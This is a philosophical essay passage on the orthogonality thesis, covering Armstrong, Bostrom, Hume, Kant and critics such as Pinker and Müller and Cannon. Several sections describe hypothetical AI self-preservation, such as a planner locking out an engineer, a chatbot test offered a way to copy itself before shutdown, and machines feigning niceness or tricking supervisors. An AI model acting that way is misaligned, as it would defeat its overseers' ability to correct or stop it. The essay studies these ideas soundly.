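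Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has a more specific doubt, according to Yudkowsky, who cautions that he may be misquoting him. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable in a powerful AI that examines itself, though he doesn't consider this the most likely outcome. The stable goals might all concern the machine's own sensory data, because such goals are easier to check during internal retraining. This would be a serious exception to the thesis. It would also be bad news for anyone hoping that machines will grow wise, because human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones.

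### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong's 2013 paper is a longer and more technical defence than Bostrom's. It opens with highly intelligent scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton). Armstrong treats this as only a hint, which seems right, since he chose the examples and all of them had human brains. His main argument begins with agents that could exist in theory, moves on to human-level AIs that people could build, and ends with superintelligent ones.

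Armstrong's argument about theoretical agents relies on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent. AIXI is about as good as any agent can be at obtaining whatever reward its designer specifies, so linking the reward to a measurable goal produces an agent that is extremely capable of achieving that goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent, with unlimited resources, trying to design a smaller AI that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. If the design works, the smaller AI is possible even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies the thesis at this stage would have to believe that, for some goal, every designer would fail to produce such an AI, including a human society that spent a million years on the problem.

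This step could fail because an agent that wants a reward signal doesn't strictly want what the signal measures. If it found a way to produce the signal without making paperclips, it would have no reason to make any. Armstrong sets aside the difficulties of measuring goals. He also assumes, but doesn't show, that the unlimited designer would find a workable design for every goal.

The second step starts from the variety of human motives, which Armstrong illustrates with saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". He thinks that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal a person has ever had. To extend the argument beyond human goals, he points out that holding a gun to a person's head will make her do almost anything without changing her intelligence. A designer could reproduce this threat within a single program. A simple component would check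 progress towards some goal and be set to erase the rest of the program if there was too little, and a capable component whose goal was to survive would do the work.

But the capable component would still only want to survive, and it might try to disable the other one if it could. Armstrong expects a humanlike mind to soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathize with their captors. That is a guess about psychology, and it may not hold for every goal. He also suggests directly changing the goals of an AI modelled on a charity worker, so that it wants to maximize paperclips instead of saving lives. He admits that this is more speculative. It would fail if the worker's concern for people was too entangled with the rest of her thinking to replace cleanly.

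Armstrong considers the thesis "most vulnerable" at the third step. People would have to create a superintelligence through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might allow only certain goals. He calls this "convergence" if every superintelligence people built would end up with one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" if large categories of goals would be out of reach but many others would remain.

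He thinks convergence is very unlikely, partly because builders who wanted a machine to have a particular goal, and suspected that growing intelligence would change it, would try everything to prevent that. Convergence would require all their attempts to fail. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

He also argues from "Oracles", superintelligent AIs that only answer questions. If someone built an Oracle that accurately predicted the results of actions, someone else could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal. This argument has the same weakness as the worked example, with the Oracle now filling in the table.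 It assumes that people can build an excellent predictor separately from the goal it will serve. Armstrong also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence, but he grants that this fails once the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any committee.

Incompleteness is harder to refute, as Armstrong acknowledges. He doesn't claim to have proved the orthogonality thesis for machines that people could build. He defends the more modest claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. Even that casts doubt on a story like Heinlein's, in which a computer becomes lonely because it has acquired enough connections.

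### Hostility without hatred

Defenders of the thesis explain why a machine with a strange goal might be dangerous by pointing to instrumental convergence. This is the idea that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. The sand-counting machine would fight off the engineer because it can't count sand once it is off. The paperclip planner would lock the door against her because it would make 900 paperclips if it kept running and none if she switched it off. A planner with the goal of helping people could also lock her out, if it would help 80 people by running and none once switched off.

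This kind of self-preservation differs from a human fear of death. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an agent might not protect its present hardware if a copy with the same goal carried on, because it would be protecting the goal rather than itself. Clarke's Hal equates disconnection with death, so a copy would probably reassure him less.

A machine could also endanger people simply because it had a use for the same resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need neither hate nor love you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." An indifferent machine might therefore not leave people alone, since living things contain a lot of energy. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip machine that took a person apart wouldn't be expressing a low opinion of human life, because it calculates only how many more paperclips there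 will be, not the value of a life. Before taking anyone apart, it might pretend to be nice if that led to more paperclips.

All of this depends on the machine's circumstances. A planner has no reason to try to lock the door if it can't, and it has a reason to cooperate with people if it gains more that way.

### Pinker, Zador and LeCun

Some people separate intelligence from goals to argue that there is little to fear. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He finds it telling that many prophets of robot takeover never imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.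 In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes will someday swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They write that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others. *The Selfish Machine* quotes their conclusion that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

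Yudkowsky makes nearly the same argument against the resentful machines of fiction. In 2006 he described what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but the future won't be full of giant cheesecakes unless the superintelligence wants to bake them. He applied this to both frightening and hopeful predictions. An AI may be able to wipe out humanity or invent medicines, but it doesn't follow that it would do either.

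Defenders of the thesis share this premise but draw a different conclusion. They reply that if intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, it doesn't bring a desire to be kind either, and that "whatever goals we set" includes goals that people set badly. Evolution may explain why some humans want power for its own sake. A machine with no such history could still want power in order to make paperclips, which would be no less harmful to its victims. Pinker, Zador and LeCun therefore have a good argument against expecting machines to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out machines seeking power as a means to other goals.

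In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker also says that a system that pursued one goal while "oblivious to every other goal", such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". But the machine that defenders imagine isn't oblivious. The paperclip planner in the worked example has exact figures for how many people each plan would help. One can define intelligence to exclude this planner, but, as with Bostrom's sand-counting machine, that wouldn't change what it does.

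Pinker adds that a technologically sophisticated society would never build such a machine and give it power. This is a prediction about builders, so it could be true even if the thesis is true too. It is reasonable for builders who understand what they are making, but the thesis's defenders are more worried about those who don't.

The disagreement continued in 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* discussed a test in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it an email saying that the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him whether the chatbot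 had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive.

Hinton's answer is more careful than his original remark because he treats survival as an instrumental goal. The chatbot in this test was told that nothing mattered except its goal, and a shutdown would have stopped it from pursuing that goal. It could have tried to save itself in order to promote renewable energy, without fearing death.

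Boudry (2026) takes a less alarmed view in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. According to a summary in Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, his main objection is that instrumental convergence relies too much on an analogy with evolved organisms. This seems unfair to Bostrom, whose argument starts from a goal and works out what would help to achieve it, whether or not the agent evolved. Boudry's better point is that people control the goals of properly designed AI systems from outside and can make those goals conditional. If a planner's goal is to make paperclips unless someone tells it to stop, stopping on request doesn't conflict with its goal, and it no longer has the same reason to prevent people from stopping it. It might still have a reason to avoid hearing the request if the designers worded the goal carelessly. The orthogonality thesis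 allows for both careful and careless designs, so it can't be used to predict how often designers will get the goal right.

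## Hume and other philosophers who separated reason from ends

The paperclip planner can predict exactly how many people a plan would help without wanting to help any of them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) argued something similar about humans, that learning a fact never moves anyone who doesn't already care about something. Two passages in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740) often come up in discussions of the orthogonality thesis. Readers easily confuse them, but one is about what moves people to act and the other is about what they can infer from facts.

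### Why reason alone moves nobody

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume tries to show that reason alone can neither move anyone to act nor oppose a passion. He counts every desire and emotion as a passion, including very mild ones. He is arguing against the view that a good person is someone whose reason controls her passions, which is how people often describe one.

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration compares ideas, as arithmetic does, while probable reasoning uses experience to work out matters of fact, especially what causes what. He doubts that anyone believes arithmetic alone moves people to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.

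Reasoning about causes is more closely connected with action, but Hume thinks it can't motivate anyone by itself either. Someone who expects pain or pleasure from an object feels averse or drawn to it, and her feeling spreads to the object's causes and effects. She discovers these connections by reasoning, so better reasoning can change what she does. But the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure. If she cared about neither the cause nor the effect, it wouldn't matter to her that one produces the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* (2001) gives a modern example: noticing that exercise leads to weight loss won't move you to exercise unless you want to lose weight.

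Hume infers that reason can't hold a passion back either. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also move people when no passion was present, which he has just denied. So he thinks the supposed struggle between reason and passion is a struggle between two passions. He calls reason the "slave of the passions" because it can only serve them.

Hume's other argument is that a passion can't contradict reason because it can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but he thinks a passion represents nothing. His anger, he says, no more refers to something else than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall.

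Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a ghost, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. Even then, he blames the belief and not the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop longing for it once convinced that it isn't. If someone makes neither mistake, their preference isn't contrary to reason, even if it is to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" or to choose their own ruin to save a complete stranger from the slightest discomfort.

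### Calm passions

Hume's comparison of anger to height is the weakest part of his argument, because anger is usually about something, such as an insult, and height isn't. But he doesn't need the comparison, because a desire can be about the world without being a claim about how the world is. A farmer's desire for rain is about rain, but dry weather doesn't make the desire false, as it would a belief that it was raining.

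A more serious objection is that people often seem to act on a judgement alone. Someone returns a lost wallet because she thinks she should, without noticing any desire to. Hume would say that she has a calm passion. Benevolence, love of life and kindness to children can all move people while producing so little emotion that they mistake these passions for reason. Critics can fairly say that this makes his theory too easy to defend, since he can suppose a calm passion whenever nobody notices a desire. He admits that people know such passions more by their effects than by how they feel. Cases like the returned wallet are therefore not evidence for his theory, even though it can explain them.

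Philosophers now call Hume's position the Humean theory of motivation. It holds that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom cites Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu among its recent defenders.

Calm passions might also explain why people expect an intelligent machine to be kind. If concern for others usually feels like good sense, people who imagine a machine with far more sense than a human will tend to assume it cares more about others too. But Hume attributes benevolence to an instinct in human nature, and a machine need not have that instinct.

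*Are human beings humean robots?* (2017) compares reason, as Hume describes it, to a computer algorithm with a predetermined purpose. An algorithm cannot question its purpose, so if human intelligence requires people to determine their own purposes, Hume's description of people is wrong. Hume could reply that a person who questions one goal does so because she cares about something else, as when someone gives up a career because she misses her children. Even if the article is right about people, its argument doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, because it describes algorithms as unable to question their purposes.

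### From "is" to "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume applies his theory of motivation to ethics. He argues that moral beliefs affect what people do and reason alone cannot, so morality doesn't come from reason alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main opponent was Samuel Clarke, who thought that people discover by reason which actions are fitting, such as gratitude in return for kindness. Clarke believed that this discovery both obliges and moves people to act.

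Hume ends the main text with a short paragraph on a different subject. He complains that writers on morality start with statements about what is the case, such as that God exists, and then switch without explanation to statements about what people ought to do. He asks them to explain how an "ought" could follow from an "is". Philosophers have long disagreed about this paragraph, and *Hume, Treatise, III, i, 1* (2009) calls the subject an "old, well-scarred" battleground.

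A philosopher can accept Hume's theory of motivation and reject the is-ought gap, or the reverse. If someone proved from plain facts that people ought to keep their promises, Hume could still say that the proof would move only people who cared about doing what they ought to do. Another philosopher might believe that nobody can deduce an "ought" from facts, but that anyone who simply sees that cruelty is wrong will be moved to avoid it.

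Yudkowsky quotes Hume's is-ought paragraph in support of the orthogonality thesis, but he sets aside whether Hume was right. He needs only a weaker claim, that people can answer simple factual questions without first answering any question about what is good. For example, you can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it would be better to go outside.

Yudkowsky applies this claim to the paperclip machine in two ways. In the simpler one, "makes more paperclips" has the same role in the machine's reasoning that "better" has in a person's. The machine ranks plans by that standard and can still reason very well about facts. But a reader may then ask why such an intelligent machine wouldn't notice that human standards are better justified than its own.

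He also offers what he calls a deeper description, in which the machine only answers factual questions about paperclips and has no opinion about what is better or justified. People who watched it could learn a lot about making paperclips but nothing about right and wrong, so its success wouldn't show that human values are unjustified.

This use of Hume would still work even if someone derived an "ought" from facts. The machine could derive it too and add it to a list of true statements without changing what it did. The argument depends on whether engineers could build a machine that makes choices based only on the number of paperclips. Someone who believes that any mind that understands an "ought" must be motivated by it will deny that they could. Hume's is-ought paragraph doesn't rebut this objection, but his theory of motivation does, if it is correct.

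### Did Hume state the thesis?

Hume's man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched doesn't meet the precursor test. He isn't especially intelligent, and his wish to avoid a scratch is an ordinary human one, though hardly anyone would rank it so high. Hume's theory implies that learning more wouldn't change a preference that isn't based on a mistake, but Hume never compares this man with a far more intelligent one.

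Hume also doesn't think human goals could be just anything. He expects people to share many sentiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people come to feel what others feel through sympathy. They sympathize most with those close to them, but they correct for this by judging a person's character from a "general point of view" that everyone can share, so they tend to approve of the same traits.

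The test's last condition is that the author makes the point about minds in general. Hume's subject is human nature, but *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* also considers other minds. His opponents believed that right and wrong bind every rational being, including God. Hume replies that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To prove their claim, his opponents would have to show that knowing what is right necessarily influences every well-disposed mind, however different those minds are. He thinks they can't show this, because people learn what causes what only from experience and shouldn't draw conclusions beyond it.

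This is an early objection to what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism, the view that knowing what is right must motivate any mind that understands it. Hume returned to the subject in his *Letter to Francis Hutcheson, March 16, 1740*, where he wrote that he wished he could avoid concluding that morality concerns only human life. If morality came from reason, he argued, it would be the same for all rational beings. But he and Hutcheson both thought it came from sentiment, and he added that nobody has any experience of what "superior Beings" feel.

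Hume considered minds greater than human ones and refused to assume that they share human feelings. He claimed only that nobody can prove that all rational minds would be moved by the same things, which is weaker than the thesis that intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible. Someone could agree with him and still suspect that every superior being is kind. By the precursor test, he supplies one of the main arguments for the orthogonality thesis but neither states nor illustrates it.

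### Whether the thesis needs Hume

Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory of motivation but does not presuppose it. The theory helps answer the objection that any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to believe that suffering is bad, and that this belief will make it want to prevent suffering. If Hume is right, the belief can't do this without the help of some desire.

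However, the orthogonality thesis doesn't follow from Hume's theory. Even if beliefs alone never motivate anyone, minds might learn their goals along with their abilities, and high intelligence might then always come with certain goals.

Bostrom also describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory were false. Suppose the sand-counting machine would have some motive to prevent suffering if it believed suffering was bad.

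If the machine's desire to count sand were stronger, it would go on counting whenever the two motives conflicted. But if deeper understanding kept strengthening the motive to prevent suffering, a sufficiently intelligent machine would eventually stop counting. The machine would also no longer care only about sand, because if two plans led it to count the same number of grains, it would choose the one that caused less suffering.

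The machine might also be extremely intelligent without ever believing that suffering is bad. To predict what people will do, it needs to know what they consider bad, but it doesn't have to agree with them. Such a machine is plausible if moral understanding requires a special capacity that planning doesn't. It is less plausible if anyone can discover moral truths by careful reasoning, as in mathematics, because a superintelligence would be very good at that.

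Finally, engineers might build a system in which nothing works like a human belief or desire. A theory about what beliefs can do wouldn't apply to such a system, so refuting a theory of human psychology wouldn't refute the thesis. But Bostrom adds the condition that the system's builders could make it pursue any given goal. That is close to assuming the thesis, so this possibility gives little reason to think the thesis true.

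The orthogonality thesis is weaker than Hume's view in one respect, because it doesn't depend on whether preferences can be contrary to reason. Hume says that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, and many philosophers disagree. Bostrom can leave that question open, as he does with Parfit's imagined man who is indifferent to pain he will feel on future Tuesdays.

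### Aristotle, Russell and Simon

Aristotle made a similar distinction more than two thousand years before Hume. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book VI, chapter 12), he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever aim a person has set. He considers it praiseworthy if the aim is noble and mere villainy if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom, in his account, requires virtue as well as cleverness.

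Bostrom's "intelligence" is close to what Aristotle calls cleverness, while someone who insists that a truly intelligent machine would be good may be thinking of practical wisdom. But Aristotle's clever people have ordinary human aims, good or bad depending on their characters. He doesn't discuss whether a much cleverer being could have an aim that no human has.

In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), Bertrand Russell defined reason as choosing the right means to an end you wish to achieve, and said it has nothing to do with choosing the end. If he wants to fly to New York, he can use reason to avoid boarding a plane for Constantinople, but his wish to go to New York doesn't come from reason. This is clearer than Hume's account, but a definition can't establish which minds are possible. Even if reason never determines ends, something else about highly intelligent beings might give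 them all the same ones.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, calls reason "wholly instrumental" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) and compares it to a "gun for hire" that can serve any goal, good or bad. This comes closest to Bostrom's wording. Simon had helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and could easily have applied the point to machines. But here he was writing about people, and he was more interested in the limits of their reasoning than in what a far more intelligent being would want.

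Aristotle, Russell and Simon don't count as precursors of the orthogonality thesis, because none of them describes a highly intelligent mind with a goal foreign to human motives or considers what would happen to a goal as intelligence grew.

### Utility functions

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes the separation of reason from ends precise. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes in a finite list, and whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Its preferences then rank the outcomes, whatever they are, and numbering them from least to most preferred gives a utility function.

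For example, these numbers represent the preferences of an ordinary person and of a man who values his finger above the world:

| Outcome | Ordinary person | Hume's man |
|---|---|---|
| Finger unhurt, world survives | 2 | 2 |
| Finger scratched, world survives | 1 | 0 |
| Finger unhurt, world destroyed | 0 | 1 |

Both columns are consistent, so decision theory allows both, but it rules out circular preferences. Suppose someone preferred the first outcome in the table to the last, the last to a scratched finger, and a scratched finger to the first. No numbers could represent these preferences, because the number for the first outcome would have to be higher than itself. Hume's account of unreasonable passions doesn't cover this fault, since a person could have circular preferences without any false belief about the world.

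The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes. To deal with risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added conditions in the 1940s. An agent that meets them acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose Hume's man gives a utility of 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the scratch and 0.9 to the destruction of the world. If he leaves the world alone and the probability of a scratch is p, his expected utility is 1 − p. This is less than 0.9 when p is more than 0.1, so he would rather destroy the world than accept more than a 10% risk of a scratch.

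As with the planner choosing among three plans, a better estimate of the risk would help both the ordinary person and Hume's man without changing what either wants. Yudkowsky describes this kind of separation when he writes that the existing mathematical specifications of ideal agents have "a free choice of utility function". A designer can replace the function without changing the rest of the formula.

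But a consistent ranking isn't enough to make a goal achievable. Yudkowsky imagines a computer that calculates a code number from a complete description of the universe, and an agent that wants this number to be zero as often as possible. The calculation scrambles the description so thoroughly that people couldn't work out how to produce a zero even if aliens offered to pay them for it. Outcomes are easy to rank by how many zeros they contain, but greater intelligence would be of little use to an agent that couldn't find out which actions lead to more zeros.

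## The case that intelligence shapes what a mind wants

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates says that someone who really knows what is good will do it. He complains that most people instead think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, love or fear can drag about. About two thousand years later, Hume took the view Socrates was complaining about, calling reason the slave of the passions. If Socrates was right about every possible mind, a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good too.

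### Socrates and Kant

Socrates rejects the common belief that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. If a man eats a rich meal that he knows will make him ill, Socrates thinks he has miscalculated. Pleasures that are close in time look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. An "art of measurement" would correct the error, and nobody who had mastered it would choose the smaller good.

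Socrates gives intelligence a large influence on behaviour in this argument, but he assumes that everyone wants the same thing. In this part of the dialogue, he treats the good as pleasure and the bad as pain. The art of measurement would also help a paperclip machine, by stopping it from overrating the paperclips it could make today. Socrates explains why minds that share a goal would make more similar choices as they learned more, but not why every mind would have that goal.

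Immanuel Kant tried to explain morality without relying on a shared desire. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he holds that the moral law comes from reason itself and so binds every rational being, human or not. It requires them to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man's plan works only if he makes an exception of himself. Kant thinks reason can both show him this and move him to stop.

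A paperclip machine that falsely promised to leave its engineers alone would be making the same kind of exception. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that greater intelligence brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. The philosopher David Chalmers had already applied the disagreement between Kant and Hume to AI in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If Kant is right, a machine that became more rational might also become more moral, but if Hume is right, its values could stay the same.

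But Kant distinguished moral reason from cleverness. In the *Groundwork* he says that a doctor who wants to cure a man and a poisoner who wants to kill him need equally good instructions. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he claims that even a nation of devils could organize a state, as long as they were intelligent. Self-interest would lead them to obey the law without making them good. So Kant accepted that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, can serve bad ends.

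Kant would deny that the devils are fully rational, and modern Kantians can say the same about the paperclip machine. They argue that any agent that acts for reasons is already committed to principles that others could share. On this view, the machine doesn't act for reasons. It might still plan extremely well, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

### Moral truths and mathematical truths

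A more recent argument compares morality with mathematics. A superintelligence would know truths that can be learned by thinking alone, such as those of calculus or the fact that no bachelor is married. If there are moral truths too, and people discover them by thinking, it would be strange for a mind far better at thinking than any human to learn the mathematical truths and miss the moral ones. A superintelligence that had been making paperclips would learn that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter, and it would presumably stop making them.

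One difficulty is that careful reasoning may not lead every mind to the same moral beliefs. Two philosophers can each remove every contradiction from their views and still disagree. A superintelligence would be very good at removing contradictions, but this would help it find the moral truth only if its starting beliefs were already close enough to that truth.

The argument also has to explain why the machine would act on what it learned. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three claims it needs:

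1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any such agent that learns what it is must act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". To show why the third matters, he imagines a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at the board game Go, and supposes that the Ten Commandments are the true morality. The machine could easily work out that killing all humans would violate them, but it would have no reason to care, because obeying them wouldn't help it win at Go.

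Häggström doubts the Tall Order is true but admits that, if it is, it would defeat most of his own case. He had argued that a machine that gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He concedes that this argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

The third claim is what Yudkowsky calls universalist moral internalism. He thinks most modern philosophers hold a different internalism, roughly that a speaker who calls an action right partly means that it motivates *her*. That view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it implies nothing about what motivates a paperclip machine.

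Someone who holds the universalist version could say that the paperclip machine isn't truly intelligent, or that it doesn't truly understand right and wrong even if it predicts perfectly what people will say about them. Yudkowsky thinks these answers only redefine "intelligent" and "understand".

She could also claim that the machine must have some defect that makes it less capable than a moral machine, which would contradict the strong form of the thesis. But the comparison with mathematics gives no reason to expect such a defect. A machine could ignore the wrongness of suffering and still build factories as well as anyone, which it could not do if it got calculus wrong.

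In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit specifies that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays knows how much the pain will hurt, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar. He is making no mistake that more intelligence would correct, so Bostrom can accept that he is irrational and deny that he is unintelligent. The case therefore doesn't help opponents of the thesis argue that intelligence would lead the man to notice that pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday and stop making an exception for it, or lead a machine to notice that paperclips are no more important than anything else.

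Unlike the paperclip machine, which never regrets the paperclips it has made, the man also has a reason to change. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain as much as anyone would, so he regularly suffers from choices he made earlier in the week. If he gave up his indifference to spare himself this suffering, he would be acting on a desire he already had.

Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts almost the whole accessible universe but leaves the Milky Way for us. A machine could therefore be wise in this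 argument's sense without looking after people as the Machines do in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict".

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They object to how people use the thesis to argue that AI could cause human extinction. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do, to a much greater degree. Human minds can question their own goals, so a superintelligence could too. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

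Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with chess. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program can't do this because it only processes what is on the board, which is also why it isn't dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's weaknesses and the risk that someone will switch it off. They ask why a machine that can take all this into account wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

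Müller and Cannon list thoughts that might occur to a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but not to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this line between the thoughts it would and wouldn't have "arbitrary".

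Häggström replies that the machine could consider every thought on the list but would accept only those it found true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is also false if "better" means "leads to more wins". If "better" means objectively better, the machine might accept the claim, but it would need the Tall Order for the claim to motivate it. The line is therefore not arbitrary, because the machine acts only on thoughts about how to win.

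He adds that such a machine might change its final goal. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would agree, because agreeing would result in more paperclips. Its reason for changing its goal comes from what it already wants, as in Bostrom's cases of agents that change their own goals.

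This reply works for a machine that has a definite final goal, but Müller and Cannon have a better case if the machine lacks one. Häggström himself leaves open whether people have any final goals. A machine without a final goal would have no settled standard for judging new goals, so thinking harder could change what it pursued.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) takes Bostrom's warnings seriously but finds some hope. If a goal is too complex for programmers to write down, the machine will have to learn it, and so must reason about what its goal is. Petersen argues that this reasoning could turn out to be ethical, because a superintelligence would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. For instance, a machine trying to work out what its designers meant by "help the patients" would need to consider what the patients want.

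That could plausibly produce a considerate machine when the goal already refers to what people want. It doesn't apply to the sand-counting machine, because a programmer could presumably write down its goal. A machine could also learn a complex goal that has little to do with anyone's welfare, and careful reasoning would then only clarify that goal.

### Competition between machines

Some opponents of the thesis don't rely on moral knowledge. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, concedes that a brilliant paperclip machine could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But the essay argues that such a machine would probably lose when machines improve themselves and compete, because the winners will tend to be those that value intelligence for its own sake.

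The philosopher Nick Land thinks that selection turns the instrumental goals most machines would share, such as survival and greater intelligence, into final ones. Something similar happens in animals, which eat because they are hungry, not because they have worked out that food will help them reproduce. In Land's view, greater intelligence eventually emerges as the final goal because it improves every other means of achieving goals.

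The essay also describes the burdens a machine would take on by staying devoted to paperclips. It would have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would have to go on caring about paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that only wanted more intelligence would avoid these burdens.

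Even a small loss of growth could matter over a long competition. Suppose two machines start out the same size. One grows by 10% in each round, while the other uses a hundredth of that growth to maintain its goal and so grows by 9.9%. After 1,000 rounds the first machine is about two and a half times as large as the second, and after 5,000 rounds it is more than ninety times as large.

But it isn't clear that the effort would grow with the machine. Remembering what a paperclip is might take a fixed amount of effort, which would soon be negligible for a machine the size of a planet. The rival would have a similar problem, because "intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip", and a machine that wanted more intelligence would have to decide what qualified as its understanding of the concept changed. And the paperclip machine could postpone making paperclips until it had beaten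 everyone else. The author grants that it could pursue science and computing power in the meantime, but doubts that its motives would survive so much change.

Selection may not favour intelligence. A commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and that in a world where programs copy quickly and need few resources, selection might favour huge numbers of simple ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with humans to rule the universe. That is true, but the answer limits the argument to contests that only intelligent agents can win.

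The author considers the strongest objection to be that a machine with a stupid goal might defeat all its rivals before competition could weed it out. The author replies that the machine would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, all of which demand great intelligence. This shows that the machine would need intelligence, as defenders of the thesis also believe, but not that it would come to want intelligence for its own sake.

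The essay's evidence from humans is also mixed. Evolution gave people simple drives, such as curiosity about the next valley and a desire for status, which now lead them to build particle colliders and ruin their lives over chess. The author infers that goals broaden as intelligence increases. This is a fair reason to doubt that a learned goal will stay narrow. But people also founded monasteries and invented birth control, so human goals seem to have spread in many directions rather than converged on intelligence.

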